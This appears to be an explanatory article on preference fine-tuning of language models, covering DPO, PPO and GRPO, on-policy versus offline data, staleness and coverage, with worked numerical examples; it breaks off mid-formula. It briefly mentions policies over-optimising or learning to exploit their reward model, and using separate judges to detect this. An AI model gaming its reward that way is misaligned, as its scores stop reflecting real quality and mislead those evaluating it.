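# Learning from suboptimal and on-policy data in preference fine-tuning of language models

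## How preference fine-tuning works and what its data consist of

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label showing which response is better. Developers use the method because it is hard to write rules for what makes an answer good. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models and then for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

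The results of preference fine-tuning depend heavily on the response pairs used. The responses may come from the model being trained, another model or people. They may be good or poor, and the label for which response is preferred may be wrong.

### From pretrained model to preference pairs

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, given a question about the capital of France, it might continue with a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

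In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses by raising the likelihood of each token. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, and a team of about 40 contractors wrote the responses. The SFT model is the starting point of the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference model, and later training discourages the policy from drifting from it.

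To collect preference pairs, the InstructGPT team took 33,000 prompts, had its models (mostly SFT models) write several responses to each, and asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36. These pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved the problem.

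In the last stage, an optimisation algorithm shifts the policy towards responses ranked highly by a judge, which can be a person, a language model or a reward model. Training recipes have become more elaborate since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, which runs SFT on about a million examples, then trains on preference pairs, then applies reinforcement learning to about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Several developers now train a set of specialist models and distil them into one.

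### From marks to rewards

A mark records only which of two responses won. To get a quantity that a policy can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the score, or reward, of a response. $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability that one response is preferred depends only on the difference in reward. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. The formula therefore allows for some labels that favor the worse response, most often when the two rewards are close.

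A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces the score as a single number. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the pairs, which pushes the score of each chosen response above that of its rejected partner. The policy then has the following goal:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

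The policy is $\pi$, the reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $D$ is the set of prompts. The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy itself writes. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are identical. $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and that a policy without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A policy that drifts too far can also become over-optimised, which means that its score still improves while its true quality falls.

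In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. The update makes the response more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. A value model, which is another network of about the same size as the policy, predicts the expected score. A clipping rule limits how far repeated updates on the same responses can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the expected score instead of using a value model. A response that scores 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.5 has an advantage of 0.3, before any rescaling. Both algorithms need new responses, and something to score them, throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither, because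 it trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised goal, which has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Estimating $Z(x)$ is expensive, since it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. They rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the policy, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss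 on the policy alone, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the chosen response is under the policy than under the reference model, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

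This example uses a single pair, with $\beta = 0.1$. The log-likelihoods in the table are far below zero because each is a sum over all the tokens of a response.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under the reference model | −50 | −48 |
| Log-likelihood under the policy after some training | −48 | −56 |
| Change | +2 | −8 |

The reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. At the first update the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. After training, the log-ratio is 2 for the chosen response and −8 for the rejected one, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−8)) = 1.0 and the loss has fallen to $-\log \sigma(1.0) = 0.313$.

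Most of that improvement came from the rejected response, which is now about 3,000 times less likely than before, while the chosen one is about seven times more likely. The part of an update that lowers the likelihood of particular responses is called the negative gradient. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, policy values of −52 and −60 would also give a loss of 0.313, even though the chosen response would have become less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. DPO also weights each pair's update by $\sigma$ of the negative margin, here 0.5 at the start and 0.27 at the end, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly count for less. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

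Developers still use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all from the second half of 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a closely related method. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

### Who wrote the responses, and when

PPO and GRPO train on the policy's own output. The DPO loss does not depend on where the two responses came from, so a team that uses DPO can take them from the policy or from another source.

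On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy or a very recent copy of it. Off-policy data come from other models, people, or a much older copy of the policy. Lambert gives an example of the kind of off-policy data used to train Olmo 3, in which the chosen response comes from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

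Offline training uses responses fixed in advance, while online training samples new ones at every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the difference as a scale. In their setup, one copy of the model writes responses and another learns, and the two are synchronised every $s$ updates. Online training has $s = 1$, offline training has $s = \infty$, and everything between is semi-online. Their semi-online runs used $s$ values of 5, 10 and 100.

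The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which model wrote the responses from when they were collected. The two can vary independently. If a team samples pairs from its SFT model and runs DPO on that fixed set, training is offline throughout. The data are on-policy at the first update, when the policy is still the SFT model, but off-policy thousands of updates later, when the policy has changed. Conversely, if a second model wrote new responses for every batch, training would be online and the data off-policy. The original outline of DPO samples both responses from the reference model. For public datasets whose source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the source model.

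### Where the marks for new responses come from

On-policy training usually uses no more human feedback than offline training does, even though the new responses it generates must be scored. The InstructGPT team ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, using a reward model fitted earlier to labelers' rankings to score the policy's responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classes such methods as offline model-based reinforcement learning, because the policy trains on its own responses but the reward model is fitted to a fixed set of comparisons. A DPO run on those comparisons and a PPO run against that reward model therefore use the same human data.

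On-policy DPO works similarly. In the instruction-following experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores them. The highest-scoring response is used as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. The scores reflect the comparisons the reward model was trained on, but no person has reviewed the new responses.

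A team can, however, send fresh samples back to its labelers, and a minority of the InstructGPT comparisons included responses from PPO policies. In mathematics, a program can check a final answer against a known solution, which gives new and mostly reliable information about every response. Lanchantin and colleagues draw the chosen response at random from the correct answers and the rejected one from the incorrect answers. They skip prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

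### Two meanings of "suboptimal"

Preference data can be suboptimal because the responses are weak, meaning no better than those the policy can already produce, or because of label errors, where the chosen response in a pair is actually the worse one. For example, one summary of a report might contain two factual mistakes and another five. Neither is worth imitating, but a label preferring the first is correct and provides true information about which is better. A label preferring the second is an error. Label errors can also occur when both responses are excellent. In the title of the paper by Tajwar and colleagues, "suboptimal" refers to the responses.

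If the preference label in the worked pair had been reversed, the first update would have been the same size in the opposite direction. Suppose the policy still learned the correct order from other pairs and reached the values in the table. The mislabelled pair would then have a margin of −1.0 and a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the same pair labelled correctly. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the policy's learned ranking, whether the label is wrong or the pair is correctly labelled but hard.

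Label errors are probably common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that labelers in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. If labelers erred independently and equally often on every pair, 72.6% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 16% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, since some pairs are harder than others and some disagreement is a matter of taste. Random errors tend to cancel over many pairs, but the policy can learn a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

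### The decisions in order

The first choice in building a preference dataset is where the responses come from. In their instruction-following experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and generated responses with the model they were training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The second choice is which responses to pair and how to label them. The team used one reward model for both, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and labeling the higher one as preferred. The next choices are the loss, for which the team compared DPO with GRPO, and how often to sample new responses, which is set by $s$.

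The team kept the version of the model with the highest length-adjusted reward on about 470 held-out prompts, then had GPT-4 and GPT-4o judge its answers on standard benchmarks. Using different judges helps detect failure because a policy that has learned to exploit its reward model will still score well on that reward model.

These decisions constrain one another. Standard GRPO needs samples from the current policy, so choosing it also determines which model generates the responses. A team that relies on human labels and has no automatic judge has to go back to its labelers every time it samples new responses.

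## Deciding whether the model should write its own training responses

A team that already has a preference dataset must decide whether to train on it as is or have the policy write new responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that generating and scoring responses throughout training can significantly raise computing and annotation costs.

By early 2024, some studies had found online reinforcement learning important for preference fine-tuning, while others had found offline methods sufficient. Tajwar and colleagues (ICML 2024) made the first systematic attempt to determine when each finding should hold. They ran the same training methods on problems whose properties they could control, then checked whether the pattern held on ordinary instructions. Training on fresh samples from the policy generally improved results, most clearly when the reference model rarely produced the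 best responses. When it produced them often, slightly older samples worked nearly as well.

### Two conditions that affect the value of fresh samples

One condition is how likely the best responses are under the reference model. Suppose that a reference model usually writes answers of about 200 words. If raters prefer answers of that length, good responses are already common and training has little to change. If raters prefer ten-word answers, the policy has to move towards responses that the reference model almost never writes. Tajwar and colleagues express this distance as

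$$D\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\, e^{r^*}\big)$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $D$ is any measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The exponential of the reward, rescaled to sum to one, is a distribution that favours the best responses. A small $D$ means that the reference model favours them too.

The other condition is how much the preference data overlap with what the reference model produces, measured by the average probability that the reference model assigns to the responses in the dataset. Overlap is high if the reference model wrote the responses, and usually low if people or a very different model did. Low overlap can cause problems with any training method. DPO learns only from the responses in the dataset, so it gets no direct information about the mistakes the policy tends to make. A reward model fitted to the dataset may misjudge responses from the policy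 that are unlike those in the dataset.

### How the experiments varied freshness

In each round of training, the policy generates $B$ responses and the reward model scores them. The training program splits the responses into minibatches of size $M$, makes one update on each minibatch, and discards the responses before the next round. Each round therefore contains $B/M$ updates.

With $M = 64$ and $B = 64$, every update uses responses from the current policy. With $B = 256$, a round has four updates, and the last one uses responses from a policy that is three updates old. This age is the staleness of the data. Tajwar and colleagues kept $M$, the number of examples in an update, fixed because changing it would also change how noisy the updates are, making the effect of staleness harder to isolate.

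The ratio $B/M$ is the synchronisation interval $s$ of Lanchantin and colleagues. The PPO experiments used $B$ values of 64, 128, 192 and 256, so they compare $s$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Because these differences are small, the experiments show what happens when a policy's own samples become slightly old, not what happens when another model's responses replace them.

### A toy problem with known rewards

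The simplest experiment was a bandit, a problem with one decision and an immediate reward. The prompt was a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and the response was a sequence of ten tokens from the same vocabulary. Each token earned a reward that depended on its number, and the reward for the response was the average over its tokens. The team used two reward functions:

$$R_1(a) = e^{-\left(\frac{a-70}{10}\right)^2} \qquad R_2(a) = e^{-\left(\frac{a-20}{10}\right)^2}$$

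Under $R_1$, token 70 gets the maximum reward of 1, tokens 60 and 80 get 0.37, and tokens 50 and 90 get 0.02. $R_2$ has the same shape but peaks at token 20. The reference policy is most likely to produce tokens around 15, with a long, thin tail towards the higher numbers. The formulas imply that about one in twenty of its tokens falls within ten places of 70, whereas roughly a third fall within ten places of 20. Before training, its average reward would be about 0.04 under $R_1$ and about 0.3 under $R_2$.

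The policy was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters, and it trained on the exact rewards, so errors in a reward model could not affect the result. Training used best-of-N, which samples several responses to a prompt (ten here) and raises the likelihood of the best one. For a fixed total number of samples, the policy learned faster and reached higher reward under both reward functions when it sampled smaller batches more often. Staleness did much less damage under $R_2$, where the reference policy already produced good tokens.

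The team also ran IPO, a method similar to DPO but with a squared-error loss, both offline and on-policy. Under $R_1$, the offline version reached a reward of 0.82 and the on-policy version reached 0.92.

### Three tasks about length

The next experiments used language models and a reward that depended only on the length of the response. This was the gold reward, meaning the measure treated as the truth. The team trained a reward model on preference pairs, as in ordinary practice, and trained the policy to maximise the reward model's scores. They could then check against the gold reward whether a policy with a rising score was really improving.

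In Min Length, shorter responses are better and the ideal length is zero. The average length in the dataset was 203, so the best responses were rare under the reference model. In Mode Length, the better response is the one closer to 203, a length the reference model produces easily. Skew Length keeps the reward from Min Length but changes the data. With 95% probability, the team cut a response to a length drawn from an exponential distribution, which gives mostly short lengths, and otherwise left the SFT model's response unaltered. Most responses in the dataset were therefore far shorter than the reference model would normally write.

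| Task | Best responses under the reference model | Overlap of the data with its output | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Rare | High | Faster learning and shorter responses |
| Mode Length | Common | High | Almost none |
| Skew Length | Rare | Low | Faster learning, with larger gaps than in Min Length |

In Min Length, PPO with $B$ = 64 or 128 raised the reward model's score faster than PPO with 192 or 256. The true length also fell further, even though the reward model was imperfect and had learned from a fixed set of comparisons. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR) showed the same trend, apart from some unstable runs. REINFORCE is a simpler relative of PPO that uses each sample for a single update. RWR imitates the policy's own samples and gives more weight to those with higher rewards.

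In Mode Length, the choice of $B$ made no significant difference to PPO. REINFORCE and RWR also ended close together at every batch size, and the most on-policy runs were sometimes less stable. A team in a similar setting could resample constantly without any benefit.

In Min Length, offline and on-policy DPO both reached an average length of 1.0, but the on-policy run took 0.4 hours on one GPU and the offline run took 1.3 hours. In Skew Length, the offline run stopped improving after 0.12 hours at a length of 11.8, whereas the on-policy run reached 0.0 in 0.4 hours. The uncertainty on the 11.8 is 14.0, so some offline runs may have done nearly as well. On-policy sampling did not guarantee a good result, because the loss matters too. PPO samples on-policy but ended Min Length at 20.5, well behind offline DPO.

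Skew Length was a favourable case of low overlap. The dataset had little in common with the reference model's usual output, but it contained many of the short responses that the policy needed to learn, so the reward model was trained on the kind of response the policy was moving towards. If the dataset had lacked both the policy's usual responses and the best ones, the reward model would have had to extrapolate to both. Tajwar and colleagues accept this limit, and state that on-policy sampling in practice needs preference data with broader coverage than the reference policy. Coverage means how well the training responses represent those that a better policy would give.

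### From length to ordinary instructions

The last test of fresh sampling used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. The reference model, a small open language model called Pythia-1.4B, generated two responses to each prompt, and a gold reward model of human preferences chose between them. The team then trained with RWR and REINFORCE at several values of $B$, and fresher samples gave a higher gold reward with both.

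This result makes it less likely that the benefit is specific to length rewards. It does not show that the rarity of good responses caused the benefit, because the team did not repeat the experiment with the best responses moved closer to the reference model. They expected the best responses to be unusual for the reference model because earlier work had found preference labels biased towards much longer responses.

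### What the small experiments leave unproved

A reward model can easily learn to score length, but judging whether a legal summary is accurate is much harder. A policy that constantly samples from itself also has many chances to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Tajwar and colleagues did not study the effect of reward model quality. They used a 7-billion-parameter model only to compare offline losses, so their evidence on fresh sampling comes from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

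The Mode Length result is also weaker than it appears, because the reference model was already close to the best possible policy and no method had much room to improve on it. The bandit with $R_2$ is a better test, because the policy began far below the maximum reward even though good tokens were common. Fresh samples still helped there, though less than under $R_1$. Together, the results support using older samples when good responses are common, but they do not show that older samples work as well as fresh ones.

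The length tasks do not include a case where the reference model already writes good responses but the dataset's responses look nothing like them. This case is realistic because a developer may have a well-trained chat model and a public dataset that older or very different models wrote.

### Results on larger models

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful follow-up comparisons in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They used a summarisation task and a Pythia model of about the same size as before. The on-policy DPO run sampled new responses in each of five rounds, while the offline run made five passes over the responses from the first round. Both runs therefore began with the same data from the same model, and only the resampling differed. Averaged over five repetitions, the on-policy runs improved significantly in both win rate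 and reward. The offline runs stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model more than five times as large. In the table below, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. The other columns show scores on tests with fixed answers.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K (mathematics) | ARC (science questions) | TruthfulQA |
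|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.97 | 75.89 | 62.54 | 52.46 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.26 | 76.50 | 65.61 | 57.16 |
| On-policy DPO, one round | 39.83 | 76.80 | 63.48 | 53.62 |
| On-policy DPO, three rounds | 45.44 | 77.33 | 64.51 | 55.54 |

On-policy DPO beat offline DPO by about four points on AlpacaEval. However, offline DPO accounted for roughly 70% of the total improvement and scored higher on ARC and TruthfulQA. Training on fresh samples still helps at 8 billion parameters, but offline DPO already works fairly well without them.

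Studies of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems have found mixed effects of staleness at this size. *GAC* (2026) introduces a method for stabilising training on old samples. In its tests with Qwen3-8B, GRPO with no staleness scored 53.8% across seven benchmarks. At a staleness of 16, the new method scored 53.7%, while existing methods designed for old data scored four to five points lower. Ordinary GRPO collapsed at a staleness of 32. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) concludes from experiments that admitting only responses below a set age can speed up improvement. However, the off-policy method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code while using its samples more efficiently.

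The harm from stale data therefore seems to depend largely on the algorithm, and model size may also matter. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that online DPO tolerated old samples better than the other algorithms they tried, and that tolerance grew with the size of the policy. If that holds generally, experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model exaggerate the need for perfectly fresh data.

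The evidence is less clear when the alternative is another model's output. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on its own responses in seven languages, then repeated the process with responses from the smaller aya-3B. They report that the gains require on-policy data. When they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain over the starting model was about 0.4 points with EuroLLM-9B's own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's. In Danish, aya-3B's responses did better, with a gain of 1.7 points against 1.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to which model wrote the data, not to the data's quality, but their experiment cannot separate the two because aya-3B scored below EuroLLM-9B in every language before training.

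Zhang and colleagues also compared offline DPO with an online version on Danish tasks. The offline version gained about 0.6 points, while the online one stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The online run had only 16 responses per prompt to choose from, compared with 64 in the main experiments, and they call the result suggestive.

Responses from a stronger outside model can be better training data than the model's own. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved Mistral-Base more than its own samples did. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been instruction-tuned, their own samples worked better. A plausible explanation is that Mistral-Base rarely wrote responses as good as those of the 72-billion-parameter model, so the outside pairs showed it something its own samples lacked. This does not contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who compared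 a policy's new samples with its older ones. But their result can't settle whether to sample from the policy or look for a better source, because good responses being rare under the reference model is a reason to do either. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* goes further and treats the quality of the chosen responses as the main influence on the result, whoever wrote them.

These larger experiments support the general claim that fresh samples help. However, none of them repeats the full design, which varies how far the best responses are from the reference model while keeping everything else fixed. The evidence for when fresh samples help most therefore still comes mainly from the toy problem and the length tasks.

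### A test to run before generating a dataset

Tajwar and colleagues do not set out a procedure for practitioners, but their condition about rare responses suggests a fairly cheap one:

1. Take a few hundred prompts that resemble the intended use, and sample many responses to each from the reference model, at the temperature planned for training.
2. Score every response with the judge that will label the training data.
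3. Set a target score for each prompt from outside the sample, such as the score of a good human answer or of a stronger model's response.
4. Count the share of responses to each prompt that reach the target, and look at how that share varies between prompts.

The outside target is needed because one sample in every set will score highest, even if all of them are poor. Zhang and colleagues drew 64 samples per prompt because earlier work in English had found little benefit beyond about 60. The temperature controls how much the samples vary. At a very low temperature they are nearly identical, so good responses will look rarer or more common than they are.

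If a share $p$ of samples reaches the target, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent samples reaches it is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Share reaching the target | 2 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

If 20% of the model's responses are good, a single batch will contain plenty of good ones, and offline training on that batch is a sensible first choice. If only 1% are good, repeated sampling can help much more. If early training raises the share from 1% to 5%, the chance of getting at least one good response in eight samples rises from 8% to 34%, so later batches are more useful than the first. No published experiment has established a threshold between these cases, so where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

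The judge's errors are most damaging when good responses are rare. Suppose 1% of responses are good, and the judge gives a high score to all of them and to 1% of the rest. About half of the high-scoring responses will then be false positives, so it helps to have a person read some of them before concluding that the model can already do the task.

The test should also include scores below the target. In the bandit with $R_1$, if the reference policy drew its tokens independently, the chance that all ten tokens of a response fell within ten places of token 70 was less than one in a trillion. On-policy training still reached a reward of 0.92, because the reward rose slightly as each token got closer to 70, so the policy could improve step by step. A wide spread of scores among the responses to a prompt suggests that similar gradual improvement is possible. It may not be possible on a task that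 gives credit only for a complete, correct answer.

When a model almost never produces good responses and partial progress earns no reward, sampling more responses from it is unlikely to help. Kim and colleagues describe earlier proofs that even an online learner can need exponentially many samples in a worst case of this kind, where the reference policy chooses between two responses and almost never picks the better one. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that online preference optimisation mostly reshapes what a model already produces. The missing responses have to come from a person, another model or further supervised training.

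A team with an existing dataset can also check how closely the dataset overlaps with the reference model. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (2025) takes 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and compares the probability a starting model gives its own responses with the probability it gives the dataset's responses. The models gave their own responses the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. A figure near 50% would indicate close overlap. Long responses have lower total probabilities than short ones, so a team whose responses vary in length should compare the average log-probability per token.

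A dataset can still be useful when its responses overlap little with the model's own. In an experiment with a model that handles both images and text, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that DPO learned slowly from a dataset gathered for a different family of models. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, then using the resulting model as the reference, narrowed the mismatch and made training more stable. Rafailov and colleagues proposed the same remedy for public datasets, and it takes less work than generating and scoring new responses.

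## Why fresh samples help without new human labels

Online training usually relies on the same human judgements as offline DPO, because the reward model that scores the policy's new responses was trained on the same preference pairs. The new responses therefore add no information about what people prefer.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under idealised conditions the two routes end at the same policy. The main conditions are that optimisation is exact and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. (DPO treats every policy as a reward function, through its log-ratios.)

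Their experiments did not match the theorem. On a summarisation task with Pythia models, they trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy from the same SFT model on the same preference pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. Online DPO performed clearly better, even though the loss, settings and number of updates were identical. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. Offline DPO had evidently not extracted all the useful information in the old labels.

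### Five explanations and how they fared

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) made the broadest search for the cause in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena. They relabelled all four with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, whose labels served as the gold standard. They then either trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the new labels, or fitted a preference model of the same size to those labels and trained the policy online against that model.

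The online and offline versions both used the IPO loss. The team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because a policy that has moved further from that model has had more opportunity both to improve and to over-optimise. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL, and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The tuning favoured offline training, since the team searched over several settings for the offline runs and kept the online settings fixed.

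Online training may help because the policy changes as it learns and so covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where the result came close to the online one. Slight shuffling did no harm. Every version used the same responses and labels, so their order mattered on most of the datasets.

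The team also tested whether the original responses were too poor to learn from. They sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policy that had generated the training data.

The test of classification accuracy had a mixed result. A DPO or IPO policy can classify a pair of responses by which one has gained more probability relative to the reference model. Offline policies peaked at about 70% accuracy on the preference data, while the separate preference models reached 70% to 90%, so better classification gives online training a better signal. But among offline policies, accuracy was only weakly correlated with response quality. Online policies produced the best responses even though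 they classified the dataset's pairs slightly worse than chance.

The team then tested whether the gap between online and offline training came from contrastive losses, which make one response more likely relative to another. They replaced IPO with a loss that trains the model only to imitate the better response in each pair. The gap remained, again except on Chat Arena. With this loss, however, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most when the loss also makes some responses less likely.

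Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, did not remove the gap either when trained against the same small preference model. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled online data came much closer to online performance as the policy grew. Training on ordinary offline data also narrowed the gap, but far more slowly.

These tests show that no single explanation accounts for the whole effect. Each factor may still matter, and the exceptions show that the answer depends on the dataset and the loss. The experiments also used T5 models that were well behind the best available in 2024.

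### Offline data near the starting policy

Tang and colleagues then looked for an offline dataset that did work. They took responses from the SFT model and from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 updates, combined them in different pairs, and had the gold model label them all.

Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model gave much better results than pairs from the two later policies. The original dataset was also hard to beat. The SFT model had trained on both responses in every original pair, so those pairs resembled its own output. A larger difference between the two responses did not help by itself.

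Offline training starts from the SFT model, so comparing that model's responses with alternatives provides feedback on whether what the policy currently writes is better or worse. A pair from two much later policies compares responses that the starting policy rarely writes. This suggests that offline data can be improved easily by having the starting model write at least one response in each pair. This reasoning doesn't explain why later rounds of sampling bring further gains.

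### Coverage, with one rare response worked through

Most theoretical explanations use coverage. Suppose that a prompt has one excellent response, to which the reference model assigns a probability of 0.001. Its reward is higher by 5 than that of every other response, and the others are all equally good. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the response a probability of

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{0.001\,e^{5}}{0.001\,e^{5} + 0.999} \approx 0.13$$

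This is 129 times its probability under the reference model. The ratio measures how poorly the reference model covers the best policy, so lower is better.

Now suppose that a team samples 10,000 pairs for this prompt.

| Probability of the response when sampling | Share of pairs that contain it | Pairs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (reference model) | 0.2% | 20 |
| 0.05 (partly trained policy) | 10% | 975 |
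| 0.13 (best policy) | 24% | 2,400 |

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the response wins 99.3% of its comparisons, so it will probably win all 20 in the first batch. Those wins show that it is good but are weak evidence of how good. The chance of 20 straight wins is 55% if the reward advantage is 3.5, 87% if it is 5, and 99% if it is 8. The best policy would give the response a probability of 0.03, 0.13 or 0.75 in those cases, so it is still very uncertain after the first batch how much training is right.

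Once the probability has risen to 0.05, about 950 pairs compare the response with a different one. It would lose about 28 of these comparisons if its advantage were 3.5, about six if it were 5, and probably none if it were 8. These counts differ enough that a batch of the same size now distinguishes the three cases.

Poor coverage also hides errors. Suppose a reward model's score is off by 2 on the rare response and exactly right on all others. Its mean squared error is only 0.004 over the reference model's responses, but it is about 0.52, or 129 times as large, over the best policy's responses.

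However, the 950 comparisons are informative only if their labels come from the raters or something equally reliable. If the labels come from a reward model that learned about this response from the original 20 pairs, they mostly repeat the model's first estimate. They can add information only if the model has learned something relevant from other responses and prompts.

### Why DPO needs wider coverage than online training

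Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a difference between the two methods that needs no new labels. They use two conditions on the reference model, both of which limit how far a policy's probabilities can exceed the reference model's:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

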